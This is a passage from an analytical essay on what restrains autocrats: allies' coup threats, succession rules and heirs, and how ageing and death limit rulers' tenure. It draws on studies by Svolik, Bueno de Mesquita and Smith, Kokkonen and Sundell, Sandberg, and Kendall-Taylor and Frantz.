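These comparisons come close to holding the ruler's character fixed. Before the Purges, Stalin shared decisions with people who could have removed him, and he stopped once they couldn't. In his case, at least, sharing power seems to have depended on their ability to remove him. We can't be sure, because he also grew older and more experienced, and because he had spent years working to destroy that check.

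Boix and Svolik also compared many dictatorships and found that leaders with legislatures stayed in office for 8.47 years on average, against 6.06 for those without. With other factors held constant, leaders with legislatures had about one-eighth the risk of a coup. That fits their theory, though rulers who already felt safe may have been more willing to allow a legislature. They had no direct measure of the balance of power, so they used a country's dependence on a few exports, reasoning that a ruler who controls one valuable resource needs fewer allies. A dictator with a diversified economy had about a 1 in 8 chance each year of creating a legislature, against 1 in 28 in a country with a single export. Legislatures also became more likely after the Cold War ended and many dictators lost their foreign backing. The theory predicts that oil exports make legislatures less likely, but Boix and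 Svolik found no significant relationship, so the support for this part of the theory is mixed.

### What established autocrats can tell us

Established autocrats are the closest we have to rulers whose allies can't check them. Stalin ruled until he had a stroke, Saddam Hussein until a foreign army occupied Iraq, and Muammar Qaddafi until a popular uprising. None was removed by his inner circle. Their conduct gives little reason to expect restraint from people whose allies can't remove them.

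But selection affects these cases especially strongly, because a ruler who didn't want unlimited power would not have made the repeated power grabs that turn a contested autocrat into an established one. These men also still faced some checks. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) write that "no dictator is inherently secure in office," and Qaddafi's fall shows that a ruler can be safe from his colleagues and still lose power to his population.

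The models can't show how common restraint is either, because they assume the answer. Gehlbach and his colleagues say that such models give autocrats the same basic desires as democratic leaders, such as survival in office and material gain, and attribute the difference in their conduct to the weaker constraints on autocrats. The models show that fear of removal could be enough to make a selfish ruler share power, but not that every ruler who shared power was selfish.

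### When fear makes rulers worse

The threat of removal can also make a ruler more violent and less competent. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models this as a cycle. A ruler who kills her opponents faces fewer challenges, but her reputation for killing makes a successor more likely to kill her. With more to lose, she fears betrayal more, so she chooses advisers for loyalty over competence. Their poor advice leads to bad decisions.

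Competence and loyalty conflict in this model because a well-informed adviser can better judge when betrayal will work. An adviser who concludes that the ruler is vulnerable can warn her, or he can tell her she is safe and collect a reward from the opposition if she falls. Suppose loyalty is worth 1 to him, the punishment for a failed betrayal is 2, and the ruler is vulnerable half the time. An adviser whose information is right 90% of the time will betray her for any reward above 1.33. One who is right only 60% of the time needs a reward above 3, because he is less sure that she will fall. A frightened ruler therefore has reason to prefer the second adviser, even though he will miss real dangers more often.

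The model also predicts more killing. A ruler who has killed opponents before has no clean reputation left to protect, so she always kills the next one she defeats. Even a ruler who has never killed anyone will kill a defeated opponent known for killing opponents, if the risk of natural death is low enough.

Egorov and Sonin apply the theory to Putin, who promoted several former bodyguards to high office and ignored experts who advised against invading Ukraine in 2022. They also cite Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait, the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands under Leopoldo Galtieri, and Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to mass famine. These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Isolation can also lead to bad advice, and Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that people have found reasons why each decision might have looked sensible at the time. Still, the mechanism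 is plausible, and it weakens the claim that checks made rulers behave better. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no reason to prefer a loyal but incompetent adviser to a competent one, though she might not use the better advice for anyone else's benefit.

### Limits on the person and limits on the power

A successful coup shows that a ruler was under a check, but it may limit only how long that person rules and leave the successor with the same powers. Svolik gives the example of Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who ousted his predecessor as president of Tunisia in 1987 and then also ruled as an autocrat.

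Mexico shows that armed rivals can remove rulers frequently without ending personal rule. In the first four decades after independence in 1821, strongmen and military commanders displaced one another so often that the country had more than 50 presidents, or about one every nine months. In 1929 Plutarco Calles founded a national party to settle disputes among the country's leaders. About a quarter of the army rebelled in response and lost, and this was the last such insurrection. From the 1930s, presidents left on schedule every six years. They had extraordinary control over cabinet appointments and the choice of a successor, but they had to respect the interests of the party and its allies, and none could build a permanent base of support.

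Mexican presidents after 1934 gave up office regularly while their party kept power for decades, so counting departures alone would overstate how much the ruling group gave up. By contrast, the legislatures that Boix and Svolik studied were associated with longer reigns for individual dictators, but they also helped allies hold those dictators to their bargains. Allies who can rebel may use the threat to limit the ruler's power itself, as England's barons did in 1215 when Magna Carta recognized their right to rebel against a king who broke its terms. Those limits mainly protect the people who can make the threat, and unarmed peasants benefit only if their interests match the barons'.

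Foreign armies can remove rulers whom nobody at home can, as they did when they occupied Iraq. Defeat in the Falklands led to Galtieri's removal and, soon afterwards, to the end of his regime. But a foreign threat can also strengthen a ruler's position at home, and in the model of Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson it makes an autocrat more likely to keep power. A neighbour's army chiefly limits what a ruler can seize abroad. It does little to protect the ruler's own subjects unless the neighbour is willing to fight for them.

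## How does the need for a successor restrain a ruler?

Even a ruler whom no ally or foreign army can remove will die eventually, and the people around her start preparing for her death long before it happens. Rush writes in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that in any personal dictatorship the coming crisis "casts a long shadow before". The ruler faces a dilemma known as the succession problem. If she names no heir, her allies can't know who will reward them after her death, and they may have to fight one another to find out. If she names one, she creates a rival who takes over as soon as she is gone.

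In 1952, the political scientist John Herz described the danger a named heir poses to a ruler and called it the crown prince problem. The heir's position gives him money and followers, which make a coup easier. Sharman (2023) points out in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* that the heir also has reasons to hurry, because if he waits, he may die before the ruler or lose his place to somebody else.

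### Why allies desert a dying ruler

In selectorate theory, allies stay loyal partly because a new ruler might drop them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use this idea to explain why an illness can weaken a ruler before it kills her. Let h be the chance that the ruler survives the coming period, and g the chance that a new ruler would keep a given supporter. If an established ruler keeps her supporters for as long as she lives, a loyal supporter keeps his place with probability

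h + (1 − h)g.

A supporter who stays loyal to the ruler keeps his place if she lives, which has probability h, or if she dies and her successor keeps him, which has probability (1 − h)g. A supporter who helps a challenger to power keeps his place with probability g. Loyalty therefore improves his chances by h(1 − g), which shrinks towards zero as her health fails and h falls.

The table shows this calculation for General Marrow with g = 0.2. The third row adds an heir to the model, and supporters expect this heir to keep them with probability 0.8.

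| Marrow's situation | h | Loyal supporter keeps his place | Defector keeps his place | Advantage of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Gravely ill, no heir | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gravely ill, trusted heir | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Unable to die | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose a place in Marrow's coalition is worth $1 million in future rewards. While she is healthy, she can pay each supporter up to $760,000 less than a challenger offers today and still keep him. Once he learns she has only an even chance of surviving, that margin falls to $400,000, so she has to pay him more or risk losing him. A trusted heir restores most of the margin, so a ruler might accept the danger of naming one. In this calculation, a ruler who couldn't die would be only slightly safer than a healthy mortal. She would gain mainly by never becoming terminally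 ill, though supporters who look decades ahead would value her immortality more.

The Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 were both chronically ill when they faced mass protests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that the rulers' supporters had too little to gain from them in future to do the unpleasant work of suppressing the crowds.

Testing the theory is difficult because leaders hide their illnesses. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used obituaries to judge how close each leader had been to a natural death and whether the cause was a chronic illness, such as cancer, that close advisers would probably have noticed. Their analysis covered 1,473 leaders, 1,220 of whom lost office at home by regular or irregular means. In the year of death, a leader with a chronic illness had nearly four times a healthy leader's risk of losing office. For leaders about to die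 of other natural causes, the risk was about 2.5 times that of a healthy leader. A year before a death from chronic illness, the risk of regular removal was already about 70% higher. The increase for coups and revolts was similar but fell just short of statistical significance.

These results support the idea that approaching death weakens a ruler, but they don't establish that desertion is the reason. The count of regular removals includes retirements, so some leaders may have stepped down because they were too ill to continue. Losing power may also have shortened some lives. The theory predicts that illness hurts autocrats more than democrats, because a place in a small coalition is worth more. The estimated increase in risk is about fourfold for leaders with the smallest coalitions and just over threefold for those with the largest, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

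Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also found that economic growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher in the year a leader died of a chronic illness than in other years in the same country. They found no such increase for other natural deaths. They argue that a dying ruler has to offer more public and private rewards and loosen political controls, which could help the economy. If illness had mainly made leaders incompetent, growth should have fallen.

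But they measured only growth, not the spending or the reforms. Growth also protects leaders from removal, so sick leaders with weak economies may have lost power early, leaving mostly those with stronger economies in the sample. If Bueno de Mesquita and Smith are right, approaching death made some rulers more generous without changing their character.

A sick ruler can avoid paying her supporters more by keeping her illness secret, because they then have no new reason to leave. The secrecy protects her but harms other people, since her allies can't agree on a successor for a vacancy they don't expect.

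### Heirs who can afford to wait

A trusted heir reassures the ruler's allies, but he protects the ruler only if he is willing to wait for power. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, makes waiting worthwhile because a son is usually much younger than his father.

Suppose Marrow is 50 and everyone on the island expects to live to 65. Her brother, who is 40, would rule for 10 years if he waited for her to die, or for 25 if he seized power now. If a failed coup means death and he cares only about his years in power, a coup is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 10/25, or 40%. Her daughter, who is 28, would rule for 22 years by waiting or 37 by seizing power, so she needs a chance of success above 59%. If Marrow never aged, neither would gain anything by waiting, and even a coup with poor odds would be tempting. An undying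 ruler wouldn't need an heir to reassure her allies, but she also couldn't pacify ambitious people by promising them the throne after her death.

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. At the start of that period, most of these states used one of two other succession rules. In elective monarchies, the elite chose a ruler, usually from within a royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the throne went to the ruler's eldest brother before any of his sons. In the table, a monarch counts as deposed if domestic opponents forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

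| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign (years) | Average age gap to successor (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 |

The raw comparison could mislead, because kings who were already strong may have been the ones able to impose primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared periods under different succession rules within each of the 12 states that changed their rules. Compared with election, the yearly risk of deposition was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture and about 2.6 times as high under agnatic seniority. This method removes the effect of permanent differences between states, but kings may still have grown stronger first and then changed the rule.

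The high risk under agnatic seniority suggests that an heir of similar age is more dangerous to a ruler than no clear heir. Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. They acknowledge that this comparison is weaker evidence, because rebels who overthrow a king may also stop his son from inheriting.

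The same pattern appears among 44 rulers of modern absolute monarchies who came to the throne after 1900. None of those who ruled under primogeniture, in Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, were deposed, while every monarchy that mixed seniority, appointment and election had at least one deposition. The sample is small, and these countries differ in many other ways.

Primogeniture had the disadvantage of choosing rulers by birth rather than ability. For the first two or three centuries, it also seems to have made monarchs more vulnerable to foreign enemies. But in the longer run its stability appears to have helped states survive. Of the 19 states that used it throughout the period, ten were still independent at the end and only one, Mallorca, had been conquered. All 11 states that used only election or agnatic seniority had disappeared.

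Succession was a serious threat to a king, but a good succession rule could greatly reduce it. The rule made him safer without requiring him to govern better, and it worked because his son could count on the king's death.

### Sharing office with a deputy

Most modern dictators have named no successor, and few have relied on heredity. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession*, an undergraduate thesis (Lee 2026), finds that autocracies had a formal successor in place only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023, and a hereditary one about 3% of the time. Yet without a successor, an orderly handover is far from certain. In *Constraining Dictatorship*, Meng classifies 44% of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 as not peaceful.

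Meng argues that a rule restrains a ruler only if it gives somebody else real power. A vice president or defence minister controls money and appointments and can build a following. If the ruler breaks her promises, other members of the elite have an obvious person to rally behind. In this account, the danger that Herz identified makes the ruler's promises believable, because she has made herself easier to replace.

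Meng contrasts Tanzania with Guinea. After independence, both had a single ruling party, a legislature that met and regular elections. Under Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, the constitution came to include a two-term limit and a rule that the vice president takes over if the president dies. Vice presidents usually stayed in post long enough to become plausible successors. Nyerere retired in 1985 and handed power to his chosen successor, and his party still governs.

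In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré accepted no term limit and no clear succession procedure. He had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. When he died after emergency heart surgery in 1984, soldiers seized power before anyone had settled the succession. They disbanded the ruling party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution.

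The contrast shows more about what happened to the two regimes than about whether either man was restrained. Touré refused to share power and kept it until he died, so the lack of an heir harmed his associates far more than him. Nyerere ruled for more than two decades before he retired. His character might explain both the constitutional limits and his decision to leave, in which case the limits may not have caused his retirement.

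Meng also studied 46 sub-Saharan African countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that leaders who started out weak faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in power longer if they accepted such rules. Wescott (2021) notes in a review of the book that leaders usually adopt succession procedures within their first year and rarely revoke them. Term limits mattered much less, because they don't identify an heir. Meng (2021) adds in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that African autocracies whose constitutions name the vice president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. A successor without a power base is little help, since other factions have no reason to fear him.

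Sharman disputes the idea that threatened rulers turn to deputies for protection. He used a machine-learning model to estimate the risk of a coup in 2,400 country-years across 103 countries, and found that autocracies at higher risk were less likely to have a vice president. Rulers may appoint deputies when they already feel safe, which would make deputies look more protective than they are and weaken the claim that the succession problem forces rulers to share power. Meng judged leaders' strength largely by how they came to power, for example by founding the state or leading a coup, whereas Sharman estimated the risk of a coup itself, so his is the more direct test of which rulers appoint deputies. It doesn't show how having a deputy affects a ruler.

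Naming an heir also disappoints everyone else who wanted the job. *The prince* (Konrad and Mui, 2017) presents a model in which appointing a prince makes him a greater threat to the king. But as Lee describes the model, the prince also helps the king fight off an ambitious duke, because he expects to inherit. Lee objects that the prince and the duke cannot join forces in this model. In Lee's own model, the prince may turn on the king, and the duke may strike before the prince becomes too strong, so naming an heir protects the ruler only in a narrow range of cases.

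Once Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe made clear that his wife would succeed him, her rival had no peaceful way to reach the presidency, and a coup ended Mugabe's rule. Mexico's presidents, who also chose their successors, managed this risk better. Each made it appear that three or four ministers were still in contention and announced his decision as late as possible, so the losers had little time to organize.

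Some powerful rulers refuse to choose a successor. Xi Jinping removed the term limit on China's presidency and declined to nominate a successor, which strengthened his authority and increased the risk of a crisis after him, according to the Lowy Institute's *After Xi*. The Austrian institute oiip describes Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as avoiding a potential successor for fear of competition within his own camp. A ruler can go without an heir for years if her allies are too weak to demand one, so the need for a successor restrains her only as far as they can punish her for not having one.

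### Purged heirs and succession wars

Rulers can also deal with the crown prince problem by removing the prince. *Last step to the throne*, a game-theoretic paper, predicts that conflict between ruler and heir is most likely in the middle of their relationship. The ruler tolerates the heir less as the heir grows more powerful, but near the end of her life she has little to gain by replacing him. The model also implies that a fixed order of succession can make conflict more likely, because the ruler can't switch to a safer candidate. This qualifies Tullock's argument, because primogeniture takes away the ruler's choice of heir. Its advantage therefore depends on the heir being young enough to wait.

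The Ottoman Empire avoided naming a crown prince for two centuries. As Sharman recounts, each sultan sent his sons to govern provinces, and when he died they raced to the capital to win over the court and the army. One became sultan and the others were murdered. This system protected the father while he lived, because no son could be sure of inheriting and so none had a crown prince's following.

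Wars of succession harm people who had no part in choosing the successor. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo, 2020) presents research by Kokkonen and Sundell on 28 states over 800 years. They studied successions after monarchs' natural deaths, because politics did not determine the timing of those deaths, and found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. Primogeniture reduced that risk. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell point out that Francisco Pizarro exploited a war of succession when he invaded the Inca Empire in 1531. Two brothers of the last emperor were already fighting for the throne.

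Modern hereditary regimes seem to handle a ruler's death well, but the evidence is thin. Of 154 leaders who died in office between 1875 and 2004, only 12 led countries with hereditary succession, and no civil war broke out in those countries in the year of the death or the year after, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *The king is dead, long live the king* (2015). With so few cases, there could have been no wars even if the true risk after each death was as high as one in five.

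These harms matter when judging the succession problem as a check on rulers. A coup threat that makes a ruler share revenue with her allies may help some of her subjects. If the same threat leads her to kill her sons or conceal a fatal illness, it harms other people without restraining anyone's use of power.

### Does the need for an heir limit power or pass it on?

Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who defended absolute sovereignty, called the right of succession an "artificial eternity of life" for the state. A good succession rule lets a king die while his office keeps all its powers. Tanzania's rules, like Mexico's, have similarly let a party continue to rule as individual presidents leave.

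A new ruler can still be weak enough to make concessions. To win over the old ruler's allies, he has to persuade them that they will be at least as well off under him as under somebody else. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, argues that Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping won power through intrigue and promises to the military and security services, although both are better known as reformers.

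*In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that an ageing leader's efforts to manage the succession also create an important but temporary check on the next leader. This check weakens as the new leader replaces the old leader's appointees and the old leader dies. The paper measures the power of autocrats around the world by how often names appear in a vast collection of digitized books.

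Medieval Europe offers the best evidence on whether such concessions lasted. Monarchs bargained most intensely with nobles and senior clergy around a succession. But *Succession, power‐sharing and the development of representative institutions in medieval Europe* (2020) argues that the resulting concessions were mostly short-term, because a succession did not permanently change the balance of power between ruler and elite.

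A lord's death sometimes gave townspeople more say in how they were governed. *Autocratic Succession and Urban Regime Change* tracks 293 cities between the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1000 to 1400, using lords' natural deaths to separate the effect of a succession from that of other upheavals. After a lord died, his cities were more likely to gain a council chosen by at least some of their citizens. A few months after Duke Henry III of Brabant died in 1261, the duchy's cities formed a league, and his successor sought their consent for all important decisions.

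The effect was stronger in walled cities, which a new lord could retake only by a long and expensive siege, and absent where the lord had an administrator living in the city. A lord's death gave townspeople an opportunity, but they needed walls or some other means of resistance to use it. If Henry III had lived for two centuries, the cities of Brabant would not have had this recurring opportunity and would have had to win the same rights from a ruler who was already secure.

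## How much do ageing and death limit a ruler's power?

Duke Henry III's death gave the cities of Brabant an opportunity, and the death of every past ruler has given subjects and rivals a similar one. How much death limits rulers' power depends on how long they would last if only other people could remove them. It seems that most would last a few years longer than they do now, though the few who have already disposed of their rivals could last for centuries.

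### Four more years

The best-known estimate comes from Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that he had used a database of political leaders to model a world in which authoritarian rulers don't age. In the model, these rulers held power for an average of four years longer than the usual 12 or so.

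Sandberg used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool in medical research for finding out what raises or lowers patients' risk of dying. It starts from a baseline hazard h₀(t), which depends only on how many years t a ruler has been in office. It then multiplies this baseline by a factor that depends on the ruler's age:

hazard = h₀(t) × e^(β × age).

Each time a ruler loses power, we compare her age with the ages of rulers who had lasted just as long and stayed in power. If the ones who fell were generally older, β is positive. With β = 0.03, for example, a ruler of 70 would face 1.8 times the risk of a ruler of 50 with the same time in office. To remove ageing, we can fix each ruler's age at what it was on her first day in power and work out how long she would last. This removes any coups and revolts that old age made easier, as well as deaths from old age, because β reflects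 both.

In Sandberg's data, a new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk falls as he removes competitors, stays fairly low for a while and then slowly climbs, partly because he ages. Sandberg said that few dictators die at home in bed and that most lose power to the people around them, which fits Svolik's counts of removals by insiders.

Sandberg described this as "a little statistical model" and seems never to have published it, so nobody else can check which rulers he included or how uncertain the four years are. People have still cited it as settled. After *Forever Leaders* (Howard, 2024) warned about leaders who never die, a reader replied that there was "actually some data on this" and gave the four-year figure. The estimate is plausible as an average, but nobody in any modern dataset has ruled for a hundred years, so the baseline hazard for a ruler's hundredth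 year can only be a guess.

### The rare ruler who never leaves

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in an online essay, *Against immortality?*, that if people had stopped ageing centuries ago, some dictator would probably have conquered the world and kept control permanently. When a reader pointed him to Sandberg's estimate, he called it "somewhat reassuring, but only somewhat". He worried about the rare dictator who rules for an extremely long time, not the average one. He doubted that the data would be rich enough to show it if 2% of dictators could hold power for a thousand years.

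He is right that the average can't settle this. Among 100 rulers, an average gain of four years could mean that every ruler gains four years, or that 98 gain two years each and the other two gain 102 each. Sandberg's model applies the same age factor to every ruler, so it isn't designed to identify a small group for whom ageing is nearly the only danger.

Death also makes such rulers hard to identify. Someone who could have held power for a thousand years but dies after 30 looks in the records like any other autocrat who died in office. Surviving for decades doesn't distinguish him either, since less secure rulers often do too. A ruler whose enemies have a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing him each year has a 98% chance of withstanding them for 20 years, and one who faces a 1 in 50 risk still has a 67% chance.

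Unageing dictators who can never be removed would also accumulate, even if they were rare. Suppose that 50 countries remain dictatorships, that an ordinary unageing dictator lasts 16 years, and that one new dictator in 50 can never be removed. A country with only ordinary dictators would have about 31 of them in 500 years. The chance that none of the 31 is permanent is 0.98³¹, or about 53%, so nearly half the countries would have a permanent ruler by then. This is a simple form of lock-in, in which some feature of a society becomes very unlikely to change. Mortality prevents it, because even a ruler with no rivals eventually dies.

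One reader objected that longer lives would also save the people best able to resist dictators, who would be far more numerous and better at cooperating. Cotton-Barratt replied that dictators might direct their violence at those people. The objection has some force if everybody stops ageing, but much less if only the ruler does, because opposition leaders would still grow old and die. Cotton-Barratt was unsure about immortality overall. He would gladly raise life expectancy by 10% or 50%, but would hesitate to multiply it by 100.

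### When the rivals are gone

Simple arithmetic shows how ageing can matter little for most rulers and enormously for a few. If a ruler's hazard, the risk that her reign ends, is the same every year, her average reign is one divided by the hazard. If reigns average 12 years, the hazard is 1/12, or 0.083 a year. If they would average 16 years without ageing, the hazard without ageing is 1/16, or 0.0625. Ageing therefore adds about 0.021, a quarter of the total risk, and coups, revolts and everything else make up the other three quarters.

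Suppose a ruler purges her rivals and cuts those other risks by nine tenths, to 0.00625. With ageing, her total hazard is then about 0.027, which gives an average reign of 37 years, compared with 160 years without ageing. The table shows the results for smaller and larger cuts.

| Risks other than ageing | Average reign with ageing (years) | Average reign without ageing (years) | Share of reigns that ageing ends |
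|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | 16 | 25% |
| Cut by half | 19 | 32 | 40% |
| Cut by three quarters | 27 | 64 | 57% |
| Cut by nine tenths | 37 | 160 | 77% |
| Cut by 99% | 47 | 1,600 | 97% |

Ageing keeps the ruler's average reign below 1/0.021, or about 48 years, however safe she becomes from rivals. Without ageing there is no such limit, and each further reduction in the threat from rivals lengthens her average reign in proportion.

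Constant hazards are a simplification. The risk of death rises steeply with age, so it is low for a ruler of 45 and high for one of 95. With a constant hazard of 0.021 a year, about one in 23 rulers who faced no other risk would hold power for 150 years, which is longer than any human can live. Ageing therefore limits rulers without rivals more firmly than the table suggests. Sandberg found that the other risks also change during a reign.

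The same arithmetic helps reconcile Sandberg's estimate with that of the economist Bryan Caplan. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan put the chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before that interview. An 80% chance of staying in power for 65 more years requires an annual hazard of about 0.0034, or 1 in 290. At the average unageing dictator's hazard of 0.0625, the chance would be less than 2%. If nine tenths of that risk were removed, it would be about 67%. Caplan's 80% and Sandberg's four years could therefore both be right if Stalin was far more secure than the average dictator.

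Most entrenched autocrats have probably not been that secure. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at autocrats since the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years and had concentrated power in their own hands. Death in office accounted for 40% of their exits, and for 50% among those aged 65 or older. Since death causes half of the older rulers' exits, if their risk of death is 4% a year, their other risks of losing power also total about 4%. Without ageing, such a ruler could expect another 25 years instead of 12.5. At a 4% yearly risk, Stalin's chance of lasting until 2018 would have been about 7%. But this is another average, and it may combine a few rulers who were almost impossible to remove with others whose regimes were about to collapse.

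### Would rivals wait for a ruler who never dies?

The table also assumes that removing ageing leaves the other risks unchanged. A ruler who never fell ill might keep her allies loyal for longer, but heirs and rivals would no longer have the reason to wait that Marrow's daughter had.

Several institutions seem to have relied on this willingness to wait. Venice limited the terms of most officials but elected its doge for life, and doges took office at 68 on average, compared with 33 for European kings of the same period. *Alternation through Death* treats the doges' advanced age as a way of limiting how long they ruled, and notes that Venice had few coups over several centuries. Popes since 1503 have similarly been elected at 64 on average and have reigned for about ten years. In the Soviet Union, Stalin took power at 44 and his successors at 62 on average, and violent struggles for power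 became less common after him. The Soviet comparison is weak evidence, since people who had lived through Stalin's purges had other reasons to avoid violence.

If impatience raised the other risks by a third, from 0.0625 to 0.083 a year, the average unageing ruler would reign for 12 years, no longer than one who ages. But impatient people can raise those risks only if they have some means of removing the ruler. An established autocrat's colleagues might be just as impatient but have no such means.

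Sandberg proposed term limits, suggesting that nobody should hold the same job for more than a century. A term limit could replace death as a source of regular turnover, but somebody has to enforce it, whereas death removes even rulers who have escaped every other limit. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve stayed for at least another decade or died in office. A revolt removed the other, Ben Ali of Tunisia, seven years later.

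### What changes when an autocrat dies

Death ends a ruler's personal power, but the system she built may change little. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution required the chairman of the Senate to take over. The prime minister took over instead, and the political system carried on much as before.

Most autocratic regimes survive a ruler's natural death in office. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) studied the 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. They counted a regime as surviving if the same group stayed in power under the same basic rules. According to their summary, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, in Good Authority, 87% of the regimes were still in place the following year and 76% five years later. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Coups took place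 in the year of the death in only 6% of cases. Regimes that depended heavily on one person were more fragile, but only 22% of them collapsed.

Another article by the same two researchers, Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, puts regime survival at 92%. The two figures differ by about four regimes out of 79. The second article covers 1946 to 2014 but doesn't specify how long a regime had to last to count as surviving, so the 92% may include regimes that fell within the following year. The 87% figure is better because its time window is clear.

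Only about 4% of rulers' deaths in office were followed by democracy (30% of those after which the regime collapsed), compared with about 26% of other exits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the difference to the ruler's inner circle. A ruler who dies in office has usually kept the loyalty of this group, whose members want to preserve their privileges and so have good reason to agree quickly on a successor.

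We can't learn what death itself changes by comparing deaths with coups and revolts, because revolts tend to happen to regimes that are already in trouble. To learn how an undying ruler would affect a regime's survival, we would have to compare regimes whose rulers died with similar regimes whose rulers lived. If 95% of the regimes whose rulers lived survived the same period, death would have raised the risk of collapse from 5% to 13%, even though most regimes survived their ruler's death.

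*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) comes closer to that comparison by using assassination attempts, whose success depends partly on luck. In November 1939, for instance, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Countries where an attempt killed the leader should therefore resemble countries where it failed, apart from the death. Jones and Olken found that successful assassinations of autocrats led on average to lasting moves towards democracy.

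The two results are compatible, because a death can make democracy more likely while most regimes still survive. But an assassination, unlike a death in old age, comes without warning and happens to rulers whom somebody already wanted to kill. Failed attempts may also have effects. If a ruler who survives an attempt cracks down on his opponents, the difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts will overstate the benefit of a ruler's death.

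Counting regimes can also miss large changes in how people live. In extracts from his chapter on totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. The Communist Party stayed in power in each country, so both cases count as regime survival, yet the two deaths may have mattered more to ordinary people than many changes of regime.

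Caplan concludes that how long totalitarian rule lasts depends mainly on succession. As long as free countries exist, he argues, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. Those leaders may then lose faith in the system and soften it once they take over. He therefore sees great danger in any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and in moves towards a world government, which would leave no free countries for comparison. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports his estimate of a 5% chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years, but puts the real risk much lower.

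Other successions went differently from those that followed Stalin and Mao. Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria from his father in 2000 and began by releasing political prisoners and loosening controls on the press, but powerful figures from his father's regime blocked further change, and he became a brutal dictator himself. North Korea's ruling family has passed on power twice without giving up its extreme control over the population.

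Kendall-Taylor and Frantz provide some broader support for Caplan's view. They found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves power, most of all after a personal ruler who had lasted 20 years or more. That result covers every kind of exit, not just deaths. The easing may also be a return to normal, because repression tends to increase late in long reigns.

Much of the effect of a ruler's death may come from replacing an extreme ruler with someone closer to the average of those who compete for power. Stalin was unusually murderous even for a dictator, so almost anyone who followed him would have killed fewer people. An unusually good ruler's successor, by the same reasoning, will probably be worse. Whether a country would be better off if its ruler never aged therefore depends partly on how she compares with her likely successors.

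The timing of a death may matter as well. Democracy followed within a year in 24% of cases where an autocrat left power after 20 years or more, compared with 48% after shorter reigns. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the way long-serving rulers weaken institutions and civil society to stay in power. Another possible explanation is that autocrats last longest in countries where democracy had little chance anyway. But if Kendall-Taylor and Frantz are even partly right, a ruler who held power for 80 years would leave even less for a democracy to build on.

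### Dictators are getting older

Ageing is already a weaker check on rulers than it was. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He tests three explanations for the rise: medicine keeps dictators alive longer, they have become better at avoiding removal, or they come to power later. The first two fit the evidence better. In democracies, elections and term limits replace leaders regularly, so better medicine has had little effect on their age.

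These two trends reinforce each other. In the hazard arithmetic, halving only the risk from ageing lengthens the average reign from 12 years to about 14, and halving only the other risks lengthens it to about 19, but halving both lengthens it to 24.

Some autocrats hope for much longer lives. In 2025, microphones in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing longevity. Xi said that people might live to 150 by the end of the century. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity* connects Putin's interest to a $26 billion Russian state programme whose scientists hope to print human organs by 2030.

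Nyrup also argues that older dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Whether an unageing ruler would do the same depends on the cause. Old dictators have usually held power for a long time, but they also have few years left and may be losing their faculties. If long tenure causes the harm, an unageing ruler would eventually be worse than any dictator so far, but if decline or a short future causes it, she might govern better than they did.

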